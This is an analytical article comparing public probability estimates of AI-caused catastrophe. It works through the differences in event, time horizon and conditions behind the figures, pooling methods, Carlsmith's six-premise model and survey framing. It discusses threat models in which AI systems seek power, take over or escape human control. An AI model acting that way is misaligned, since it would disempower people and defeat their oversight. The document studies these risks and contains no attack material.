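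Yampolskiy's estimates of the probability of catastrophe in the next hundred years range from 99.9% to 99.999999%, which puts humanity's chance of avoiding it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred million. He argues that people would have to keep control of superintelligence forever, and that a single failure would be enough for catastrophe. Even a small yearly risk adds up to near-certainty over an unlimited period, but the yearly risk must be high to do so within a hundred years. A 1% risk each year gives about a 63% chance of disaster in a century, and reaching 99.9% requires a risk of almost 7% every year.

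The mathematician Timothy Gowers has explained at length why he has no figure. He writes that he used to worry more about climate change, and that until recently his objections to the idea of extinction by AI were the obvious ones. In an unpublished three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Hinton's point about subgoals is one of the standard answers. Gowers now sorts arguments into layers, starting with the obvious objections, then the replies to them, then the replies to those. He doesn't think he has worked through enough layers to recommend a conclusion.

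Despite his uncertainty, he agreed to advise a new institute, founded by 2026 Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman, that applies mathematics to AI safety. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average, or 0.1% of the world's population. The calculation requires an estimate of how much the institute could help, but the result is the same whether the probability falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%.

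### Who counts as an academic

Most of these people have worked for AI companies, and several gave their best-known figures soon before or after changing jobs.

| Speaker | University | AI company | Figure, and when given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Toronto (emeritus) | Google until May 2023 | More than 50%, or 10–20% after allowing for others' views; a year after leaving |
| Yoshua Bengio | Montréal | Never employed by a frontier lab | 20%; July 2023 |
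| Yann LeCun | New York University | Meta, then his own company, AMI Labs | Less than 0.01%; while at Meta |
| Scott Aaronson | Texas at Austin | OpenAI, on leave from 2022 to 2024 | 5–50%; two years after leaving |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto | Anthropic, where he led a safety team | 85%; after leaving |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Louisville | None known | 99.9% or more; several occasions |

Classifying each statement by the speaker's main employer at the time would put Hinton's "not inconceivable" under Google and LeCun's asteroid comparison under Meta. Moving LeCun would raise the lowest number among the academics from less than 0.01% to 5%, the bottom of Aaronson's range, and make the academics look much more worried as a group. But LeCun was a professor at New York University the whole time, so leaving him with the academics is just as defensible.

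Some academics have less visible ties to the labs. Aaron Snoswell, one of the five academics who answered the question about existential risk, disclosed that he had belonged to a team with research funding from OpenAI. Journalists also mix academics with lab leaders. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported the reaction to Coxon and Hubinger under a photograph of Hinton, but began with Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same month. Christiano had said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

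The two groups also influence each other's opinions. Hinton's 10–20% estimate allows for the views of everybody he knows, which must include people at the labs, and he has said he agrees with Elon Musk, who runs one AI company and helped to found another. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supports his warning by pointing out that even the chief executives in the race admit it could cause human extinction. Similar figures from an academic and an executive are therefore not independent evidence. One may have persuaded the other, or both may have heard the same arguments from the same people.

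A comparison between "the labs" and "academia" therefore depends heavily on who goes in which group, and academics disagree with each other much more than academia as a whole differs from the labs. It would help to record both each speaker's job at the time and whether they had ever worked on AI safety. Aaronson and Duvenaud would then be grouped with Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, as safety researchers who had left a lab, and LeCun with the executives, because he runs an AI company.

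## Putting the statements on a common scale

When Axios reported Evan Hubinger's warning, it said that AI's most influential figures had echoed his position for years, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% and Dario Amodei's 25% as examples. Although the percentages look alike, Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, Hinton about extinction within thirty, and Amodei about things going "really, really badly" at any time. Comparing their views requires adjusting for the event, the time horizon and any conditions attached to each estimate, and most speakers have not given the information needed for each adjustment.

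### Event

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, published separate probabilities for several events. These estimates are the best guide to how much the choice of event matters. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks them down.

| Event | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that people build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
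| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% everything else |

The first two events overlap, because a takeover in which most people die counts as both. The probability of at least one is 22 + 20 − 11, or 31%. The other 15 percentage points cover futures that go permanently wrong even though most people survive and stay in charge of AI.

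Christiano could therefore have honestly answered a question about his p(doom) with 20%, 22% or 46%. The 50% that lists usually give for him is the 46% rounded. Some lists describe his 20% as a probability of extinction, but he explained that by "most humans" he meant more than half.

He warned readers not to take the numbers too literally. On different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66% for the same event. That variation is about as large as the gap between his figures for takeover and for a ruined future, so a reader who found those two figures in separate interviews could not tell whether he meant different events or had given different estimates of the same one.

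Christiano's list can't be used to convert other people's estimates, because people differ in how much of their probability of a bad outcome they assign to mass death or extinction. Christiano's probability that most people die is 20 ÷ 46, or 43%, of his probability of a ruined future. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put doom at 12% in 2025 and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, a ratio of at least 75%. Amodei's 25% for things going really badly would become about 11% for mass death with Christiano's ratio, and about 19% with Buterin's minimum ratio. Amodei has not given a ratio of his own, so neither result is his estimate.

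A broader event's probability is always an upper limit on the probability of any narrower event it includes. Amodei would surely count extinction as things going really badly, so his probability of extinction over the same period is at most 25%.

### Horizon

Converting between time horizons takes a little algebra. Suppose the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe in a year given that it hasn't happened yet, is the same every year. Call it h. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. The probability of a catastrophe within T years is therefore:

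p(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Hubinger's figure was more than 10% over ten years. Taking it as exactly 10% gives (1 − h)^10 = 0.9, so the annual probability h is about 1.05%. At that rate, the probability over thirty years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Hinton's 10–20% needs the opposite conversion. Newspapers reported it in December 2024 as his estimate for the next thirty years, and the newsletter article *What Are the Odds?* (2026) gives the same horizon. Over ten years, 10% becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/3), or about 3.5%, and 20% becomes 1 − 0.8^(1/3), or about 7%.

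By this calculation, Hinton was noticeably less worried in 2024 than Hubinger was in 2026, even though Hinton's headline figure was equal or higher. Hinton has since said that a 10% chance over ten years is not unreasonable, so the two may agree now.

The weak point is the constant hazard rate. It assumes the risk is the same every year, which is strange for a danger that depends on a technology nobody has built yet. Christiano's own estimates don't fit it. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would give 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, over three years. To reach 15%, the risk has to average nearly 6% a year in the second and third years.

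The increase follows from his view that AI could take over AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months of that, he writes, algorithms could advance more than they have in the almost ten years since researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind current language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence. On this account, most of the danger comes after AI research is automated, and the timing of that is unknown.

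Three invented cases show how much this could change Hubinger's thirty-year figure. Each starts from a 10% chance of extinction in the first ten years.

- If superintelligence arrives within the decade and people either lose control of it at once or become permanently safe, the thirty-year figure is still 10%.
- If the hazard rate is constant, it is 27%.
- If there is no risk for eight years, and then about 5% a year from the ninth year on, it is 69%.

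Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is also affects how a ten-year figure converts to a thirty-year one. Someone might give an 80% chance that AI is harmless and a 20% chance that it is dangerous enough to have a 50% chance of killing everyone each decade. Their ten-year figure is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, the same as in the other cases. But their thirty-year figure is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³), or only 17.5%, because every safe decade would be evidence that AI is harmless.

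The formula is still useful for showing that 10% over ten years and 10% over thirty years are different claims. But the only safe conclusion about Hubinger's thirty-year probability is that it is more than 10%, because a longer period can't make extinction less likely. For the same reason, Hinton's ten-year probability in 2024 was at most 20%.

### Condition

Geoffrey Irving has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In his Time essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50%. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, and he calls for an immediate pause in AI development.

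The quoted words could mean that half of all possible futures end this way, or half of those in which someone builds such systems. One published list, citing a post he made on X later that month, gives the figure with the condition that someone creates superintelligence. If that is what he meant, the overall probability is:

P(everyone dies) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × 50%

There is no second term for futures without superintelligence, because it can't kill anyone if it doesn't exist.

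People disagree a lot about the missing input. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI improves itself until it is more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, puts it above 50%. Irving's figure becomes 10% if we use Erdil's estimate, and 30% if we use 60%, which would fit Kokotajlo's view. Two people who fully agree with Irving about superintelligence could therefore still have overall estimates that differ by a factor of three.

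Neither the 10% nor the 30% is an estimate by Irving, Erdil or Kokotajlo. Irving might think superintelligence would be more dangerous if it arrived before 2029, because people would have less time to prepare, in which case 50% would be too low. The similar calculation for Shane Legg, which gave 2.5–25%, is more reliable because he supplied both inputs himself.

Irving's 50% reflects several unresolved basic debates about AI safety, and he says he isn't claiming precision. Unresolved debates are a fair reason to avoid extreme estimates, but they don't lead specifically to 50%. If the outcome depended on three independent coin flips, the chance of disaster would be 12.5% if all three had to go wrong to cause it, and 87.5% if all three had to go right to prevent it.

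Another common condition is how hard people try to prevent a catastrophe. In 2023 Christiano told readers of his list that his 15% probability of a takeover by AI that people build would rise to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one. He added that it isn't clear what "no effort" would mean, since companies have ordinary commercial reasons to make their products behave well. Without a clear meaning, nobody can give that condition a probability or convert the 50% into an overall estimate.

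Christiano's later remarks show how quickly a probability can lose the condition attached to it. In Toronto on 9 November 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series that Hinton organises, by calling an AI takeover within three years a "high risk". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people no more able to stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

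Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, restated this as a coin toss that "may be the best odds we get" over the next year or so. That shortens three years to about one and presents Christiano's estimate for the most reckless course as the best odds available. Wells states the condition correctly, but his subtitle says AI will "probably kill most of us". Christiano said that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below 50%, as heart disease does.

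In September, his overall estimate for three years was 15%. If he still held it in November, the coin flip would mean he gave full-speed development at most a 30% chance, because 0.3 × 50% is already 15%. It seems more likely that he had become more worried, since he told the audience that progress over the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming.

His figures for the next year probably rose as well, but by less than the headlines suggest. In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked him for the risk of a takeover in the next 6–12 months. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Constantin (2026) treats this as a point estimate in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But the 4% Christiano gave in September also fits that description in relative terms,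 because it is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. In the lectures, he gave a 20% chance of being dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year because of misaligned AI. This is better evidence that he had changed his mind, although it covers more outcomes than a takeover.

### Where conversion has to stop

The safest way to put the statements on a common scale is to use only what follows from each speaker's own words. The table does this for the probability that AI causes human extinction within ten years of each statement.

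| Speaker and date | Statement | Probability of extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, October 2026 | One in three, this event | One in three |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10%, this event | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25%, things go really, really badly | At most 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20%, extinction within 30 years | At most 20% |
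| Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 | About 20%, human-level AI within a decade leads to catastrophe | At most about 20%, if only human-level AI could kill everyone |
| Benjamin Mann, July 2025 | 0–10%, any extremely bad outcome | At most 10% |
| Yann LeCun, April 2024 | Less likely than an asteroid catastrophe | Far below 1% |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | 15%, loss of control within three years | Could be higher or lower than 15% |
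| Sam Altman, July 2026 | "Very low", extinction | No figure |

Even the safe rules can't put a limit on Christiano's answer, because his question differs from this scale in two ways and we don't know which has the larger effect. His event is broader than extinction, which would make his figure too high, but his horizon is shorter than ten years, which would make it too low.

The table establishes some disagreements. Turner's probability is higher than any that Amodei, Hinton, Bengio or Mann could have held when they spoke. Hubinger's is higher than Mann's and far higher than LeCun's, but the table can't show whether it is higher than Amodei's, Hinton's or Bengio's.

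Converting the statements further would only appear to settle the comparison. To convert Amodei's 25% into a probability of extinction within ten years, a reader could borrow an event ratio of 43% or 75% and guess that between a third and all of the risk falls in the first decade, but Amodei gave neither of these inputs. The result ranges from about 4% to 19%, with Hubinger's 10% near the middle.

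### Pooling

People often want to combine several experts' estimates into one. As an illustration, we can use 15% for Hinton (the middle of his range), 20% for Bengio and 0.01% for LeCun. Three common methods of combining these figures give very different answers.

The ordinary mean is (15 + 20 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 11.7%. This is the right answer for someone who thinks each expert has a one in three chance of being the one whose probability is correct. High estimates dominate the mean, so it would hardly change if LeCun lowered his estimate by a factor of a hundred.

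With only three people, the median is one person's estimate, Hinton's 15%. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so one extreme answer can't distort it, but it also doesn't reflect how confident the person giving that answer is.

The geometric mean of odds works with the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. The odds for 15% are 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. For 20% they are 0.25, and for 0.01% about 0.0001. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives:

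(0.176 × 0.25 × 0.0001)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0164

Odds of 0.0164 correspond to a probability of about 1.6%. The geometric mean of odds fits well with Bayes' rule because if new evidence doubles each expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, which is not true of the ordinary mean of probabilities. But it gives the difference between 0.01% and 0.0001% the same weight as the difference between odds of 1 to 1 and 100 to 1. People who speak loosely about tiny probabilities can then have a huge influence, and anyone who says exactly zero brings the result to zero.

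| Estimates pooled | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton 15%, Bengio 20%, LeCun 0.01% | 11.7% | 15% | 1.6% |
| LeCun at 0.0001%, roughly the risk from an asteroid this century | 11.7% | 15% | 0.35% |
| Hinton at 50%, close to his independent impression | 23% | 20% | 2.8% |
| David Duvenaud (85%) in place of LeCun | 40% | 20% | 39% |

Hinton's independent impression is the better one to pool. It was "more than 50%", so the results for 50% are minimums. In the last row, the mean and the geometric mean of odds nearly agree because Duvenaud's estimate is much less extreme than LeCun's. Replacing one of the three people changes the geometric mean from under 2% to almost 40%, so the choice of people can affect the result even more than the choice of method.

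The three men were talking about different events and time horizons, and no method solves that problem. Pooling their figures therefore does not give the probability of any particular event.

### Comparing the groups

Six people gave figures while they were at a frontier lab or, in Christiano's case, joining one's board: Amodei (25% in his latest statement), Mann (0–10%), Hubinger (more than 10%), Jan Leike (10–90%), Legg (5–50%) and Christiano (15% over three years). Six academics have given figures, or comparisons that people convert into figures: Hinton (10–20%), Bengio (20%), LeCun (below 0.01%), Scott Aaronson (5–50%), Duvenaud (85%) and Roman Yampolskiy (at least 99.9%).

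The statements cover different events and time horizons, which is why Simon Fraser University's chart of such estimates advises caution in comparing them directly. A rough comparison can still show whether there is a large difference to explain. With Hubinger entered at 10%, the median of everyone's lowest figures is 10% for the labs and 15% for the academics, and the median of their highest figures is 20% for the labs and 35% for the academics.

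The academics look somewhat more worried than the lab leaders, but the difference between the groups is much smaller than the disagreement among the academics. Measured as odds, the academic median is about twice the lab median, while Yampolskiy's estimate is about ten million times LeCun's. The difference between the medians also depends on Yampolskiy alone, since without him the academic median is 10–20%, the same as the labs'.

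Different definitions explain some of the spread within each group, but probably not most of it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, all participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero.

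Both medians also leave out people who gave no number. At the labs these include Altman, Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim. Among the academics they include Michael Jordan, who calls superintelligence science fiction, and the three of five academics who said in 2025 that AI poses no existential risk. If all seven were entered at 1%, an invented figure, the lab median would fall to 5–10% and the academic median to about 3–10%, making the academics look slightly less worried than the labs. Nobody knows what numbers the seven would give, but the order of the two groups depends on them.

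Some people don't form an estimate. Gowers, who has no figure, admits he avoided thinking about extinction by AI partly because he might then feel obliged to do something about it. If others feel the same, the academics who have a p(doom) are mostly people who already found the subject worrying, plus a few who think the worry is so mistaken that they want to say so.

Surveys reduce this problem because the researchers running them choose whom to ask. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. The median is well below that of the six academics, which suggests that selection for fame and strong opinions raises the estimates on the public record. No equivalent survey covers frontier lab staff, so surveys can't show whether the labs differ from the rest of the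 field.

The available figures therefore don't support the claim that lab leaders are more worried than academics, or the reverse. The academics' figures do span a wider range, because none of the six people at the labs gave a figure as extreme as LeCun's or Yampolskiy's. Who chooses to work at a lab could explain part of this difference. People who are certain of catastrophe probably stay away from the labs, and someone who thought the danger as remote as LeCun does would have little reason to lead a lab's alignment research.

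## How an interview answer differs from a worked-out estimate

When Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom) on stage in 2025, Amodei had a few seconds to decide what counted as doom and how likely it was. He answered 25%. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, reached his 2021 estimate of roughly 5% over about fifty pages of argument. Readers can see which step in Carlsmith's estimate they disagree with, which they can't do with Amodei's.

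### Answering on the spot

Interviewers rarely say what they mean by doom, so a speaker first has to decide which event to estimate. Speakers also have no time on stage to estimate each danger separately and combine the estimates. Many probably repeat the figure they gave last time or pick one that matches how worried they feel.

A number already mentioned in the conversation, even an irrelevant one, can also shift the answer towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number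 they are given and adjust it too little.

Expertise only partly protects people from being swayed by a number they are shown. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale let estate agents inspect a house and gave them information packs with different asking prices. Agents who saw a higher asking price valued the same house more highly.

Interviewers often supply an anchor when they ask about AI. Emily Chang quoted 10–25% to Amodei before asking about it, and Lex Fridman gave Sundar Pichai his own estimate of 10% before asking for Pichai's. When Geoffrey Hinton said on *Newsnight* that 10% was not unreasonable, he was responding to Evan Hubinger's figure, and he might have said the same about 5% or 20%. Unlike a random number from a wheel, Hubinger's figure is some evidence about the risk, so moving towards it isn't necessarily a mistake.

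People also anchor on their own first answer when they make two related estimates. That may be why Hinton and Alex Turner each gave the same figure for an AI takeover as for extinction.

Most of the public figures are 10%, 20% or 50%, or ranges that end in one of them. Some of the exceptions come from people who wrote out several estimates together, such as Paul Christiano's 22% and 46%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) found that sorting forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into a few broad categories made them less accurate. Those forecasters could learn from how their questions turned out, but nobody knows whether anyone can tell a 10% chance of AI catastrophe from a 13% one, so rounding may lose little there. Rounding matters more for low probabilities, because someone who uses only multiples of ten has to report 2% as either 0% or 10%.

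In a 1999 paper, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Geoffrey Irving's 50%, which he based on several unresolved debates about AI safety, may partly be an answer of this kind.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of one kind of catastrophe by 2070. It involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The systems also make plans and take into account how gaining power over people would help those plans succeed.

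He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

1. **Timelines, 65%.** It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. This is his forecast of AI progress, based partly on his colleagues' research.
2. **Incentives, 80%.** There are strong reasons to build them, because planning is useful for so many tasks. The other 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead.
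3. **Alignment difficulty, 40%.** It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use. Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems.
4. **High-impact failures, 65%.** Some systems in use do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He expected careless developers to take the risk and others to feel pressure to follow, though smaller accidents might warn people first.
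5. **Disempowerment, 40%.** The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from losing control of the world.
6. **Catastrophe, 95%.** This loss of power destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. He wrote that he had not thought about this premise very much.

The probability that all six are true is their product:

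0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit every premise. The estimate also excludes catastrophes caused by dictators or terrorists using AI that obeys them, so it covers less than what most people mean by doom.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note he added to the report has only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had revised. They can still try their own changes to the original breakdown. AI agents can now complete long tasks, so someone repeating the exercise in late 2026 might put Timelines and Incentives close to 100%. With both at 100% and the other four premises unchanged, the product is 9.9%.

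His most recent public figure is much vaguer. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. "Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and he gave no time frame. According to his forum profile, he works at Anthropic on the values of its AI, Claude, but when he wrote this he had just left Open Philanthropy and had not yet started there. An accurate record would therefore not attribute this figure or his two earlier ones to a frontier lab employee.

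A worked-out estimate can still be unstable. When Carlsmith entered low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

What the premises do well is locate disagreements. The forecasting company Good Judgment put them to a group of superforecasters, whose results from May 2023 appear in Carlsmith's follow-up post, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

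| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

If Carlsmith and the superforecasters had given only their totals in interviews, 5% and 0.2%, readers would not have seen where they disagreed. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought it twice as likely that people would be able to build dangerous systems, would want to, and would find alignment much harder. Their total is lower because they expected people to contain the damage, and because they were far less sure that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe.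 Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on that last question because he considers it largely a matter of ethics.

### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Some people who are more worried than Carlsmith think his method produces low numbers whatever the truth is, a problem they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters are often reluctant to go above 90% for anything uncertain, and six premises at 90% multiply to only 53%. Splitting the same argument into twelve premises at 90% would reduce the result to 28%. People also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, for example, alignment would probably be very hard and governments would probably be reacting badly, which would make the later premises more likely. A catastrophe could also happen even if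 one of the premises were false.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, made this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. These multiply to 77%, which he thought was still somewhat too low, partly because of the fallacy.

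Carlsmith had anticipated the objection in his report. He replied that some events really do require many steps, and that estimating the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen for it to come true. He agreed that catastrophe could happen in other ways, which makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound. He also tried the three-premise version, with 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, as he partly admits, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

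The superforecasters' answers offer some support for the objection. Asked for the overall probability that all six premises were true, they said 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. Part of that gap may come from multiplying medians, since the median forecaster may differ from one premise to the next. But Carlsmith and Soares reached 5% and 77% with the same three premises, so the fallacy can't explain much of their disagreement, which is about AI and alignment in particular.

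### How the form of the question changes the answer

A large survey of AI researchers shows how much small changes in wording matter. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Each person received one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the earlier version of the paper, gives the full wordings.

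| Cause in the question | Deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" | "Within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it assigned the versions at random, so any differences come from the wording or from chance. Adding a deadline lowered the answers, as it should. Naming loss of control doubled the median, which is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The change is smaller than the doubling suggests. People favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give at least 10%, and the difference between 47% and 51% of respondents doing so could be chance.

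Another question had a larger effect. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and divide 100% between five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average fell to 9%, from 16.2% on the plain question about AI advances, even though assuming very capable AI and covering more bad outcomes should have raised it. Having to give part of the 100% to good outcomes may have reminded people how many other ways things could turn out.

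*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the plain question for an audience at Harvard University, replacing the blank space for a number with a set of bands and adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. This gap is hard to interpret because the bands and the extra word may have contributed, but so may the years between the surveys and the kind of person who chooses to attend an event about AI risk.

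In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers said that the framing of the researchers' survey was biased towards alarm. The similar medians do not rule this out, because every version mentioned extinction and asked for a probability. If either raises people's answers, it would have raised them in every version.

There is evidence that asking for a percentage leads people to give higher probabilities. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample a scale with ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median for extinction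 caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than in the first survey. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

People clearly did not hold both beliefs. Most had probably never thought of a number and based their answer on the scale. Percentages usually describe things like elections and rain, where the answer is between 5% and 95%, while "1 in X" suggests lotteries. The "1 in X" answers aren't obviously better than the percentages. At 1 in 15 million, extinction from all causes together would be much less likely than an asteroid or comet catastrophe alone, which Toby Ord puts at one in a million.

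The follow-up both changed the format and added examples, so it doesn't show which change mattered. An experiment could separate the two by giving one group examples of rare events as percentages and another group examples of common events as odds. It would also help to test experts. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader asks whether the median AI expert might have said 1 in 50,000 if asked for odds. Experts who already have a view would probably change their answers less than the public, but even a small fraction of a 600,000-fold change would matter. This effect could explain some of the gap between Yann LeCun and Hinton, since LeCun compares AI with asteroids while interviewers ask Hinton for percentages.

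The institute explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then to overestimate them. An interviewer may therefore raise the answer just by asking about doom. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The estimates could be too high or too low.

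### What a spoken "10%" can mean

Someone who says 10% may be reporting how likely they think a catastrophe is. If so, they would give a lower figure for a shorter period or a narrower event.

Others use 10% to mean that the risk is too large to ignore. Hinton's remarks that 1% would be foolish and that 10% was not unreasonable fit this reading. A speaker who means this might just as readily say 5% or 20%, and might give the same answer for extinction, takeover and a ruined economy. Still others may say 10% out of deep uncertainty, because they have no way to work out the risk and think it would be arrogant to go much lower.

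The difference matters when people calculate with the number. Multiplying 10% by the world's population gives about 800 million expected deaths, but this figure means little if the speaker only meant that the subject deserves attention.

A range can show the uncertainty. Philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities think that a rational person's belief is sometimes a set of probabilities. In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The chance of drawing red is one in three, while the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two in three. Most people who had to pick one number for black would also say one in three, but that number doesn't show how much less they know about black. The chance of AI catastrophe is like the chance of drawing black, except that nobody knows how many balls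 are in the urn. *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (2018) similarly regards probabilities as a problematic way to describe existential risks, because they are ambiguous.

The main objection to giving a range is that people still have to make decisions. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. Someone who says 10% should support it, but someone who says 1–40% needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. Very wide ranges, such as Jan Leike's 10–90%, also rule out little. Ranges can mean different things, too. Carlsmith's 1–40% shows how his estimate changes with his assumptions, while another speaker's might show how the risk depends on what governments do. The best compromise is probably to give a central figure, a range and a sentence about what the range covers, which would add about ten seconds to an interview answer.

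### Questions to ask next

In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, much of the disagreement between people worried about AI and sceptics was about when it might cause a disaster, rather than whether it is dangerous. The project brought together 22 people from both groups, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. According to Karger, the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, they said 40% and 30%.

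An interviewer could get most of the missing information by asking these questions, without mentioning anyone else's figure first:

- What exactly happens in the outcome you are describing? Would it count if everyone survived but AI was in charge?
- By what year? What would your figure be for the next ten years, and for this century?
- Are you assuming that someone builds superintelligence? If so, how likely is that?
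- Is this your own view, or have you adjusted it because other people disagree?
- What is the lowest figure you would find reasonable, and the highest?
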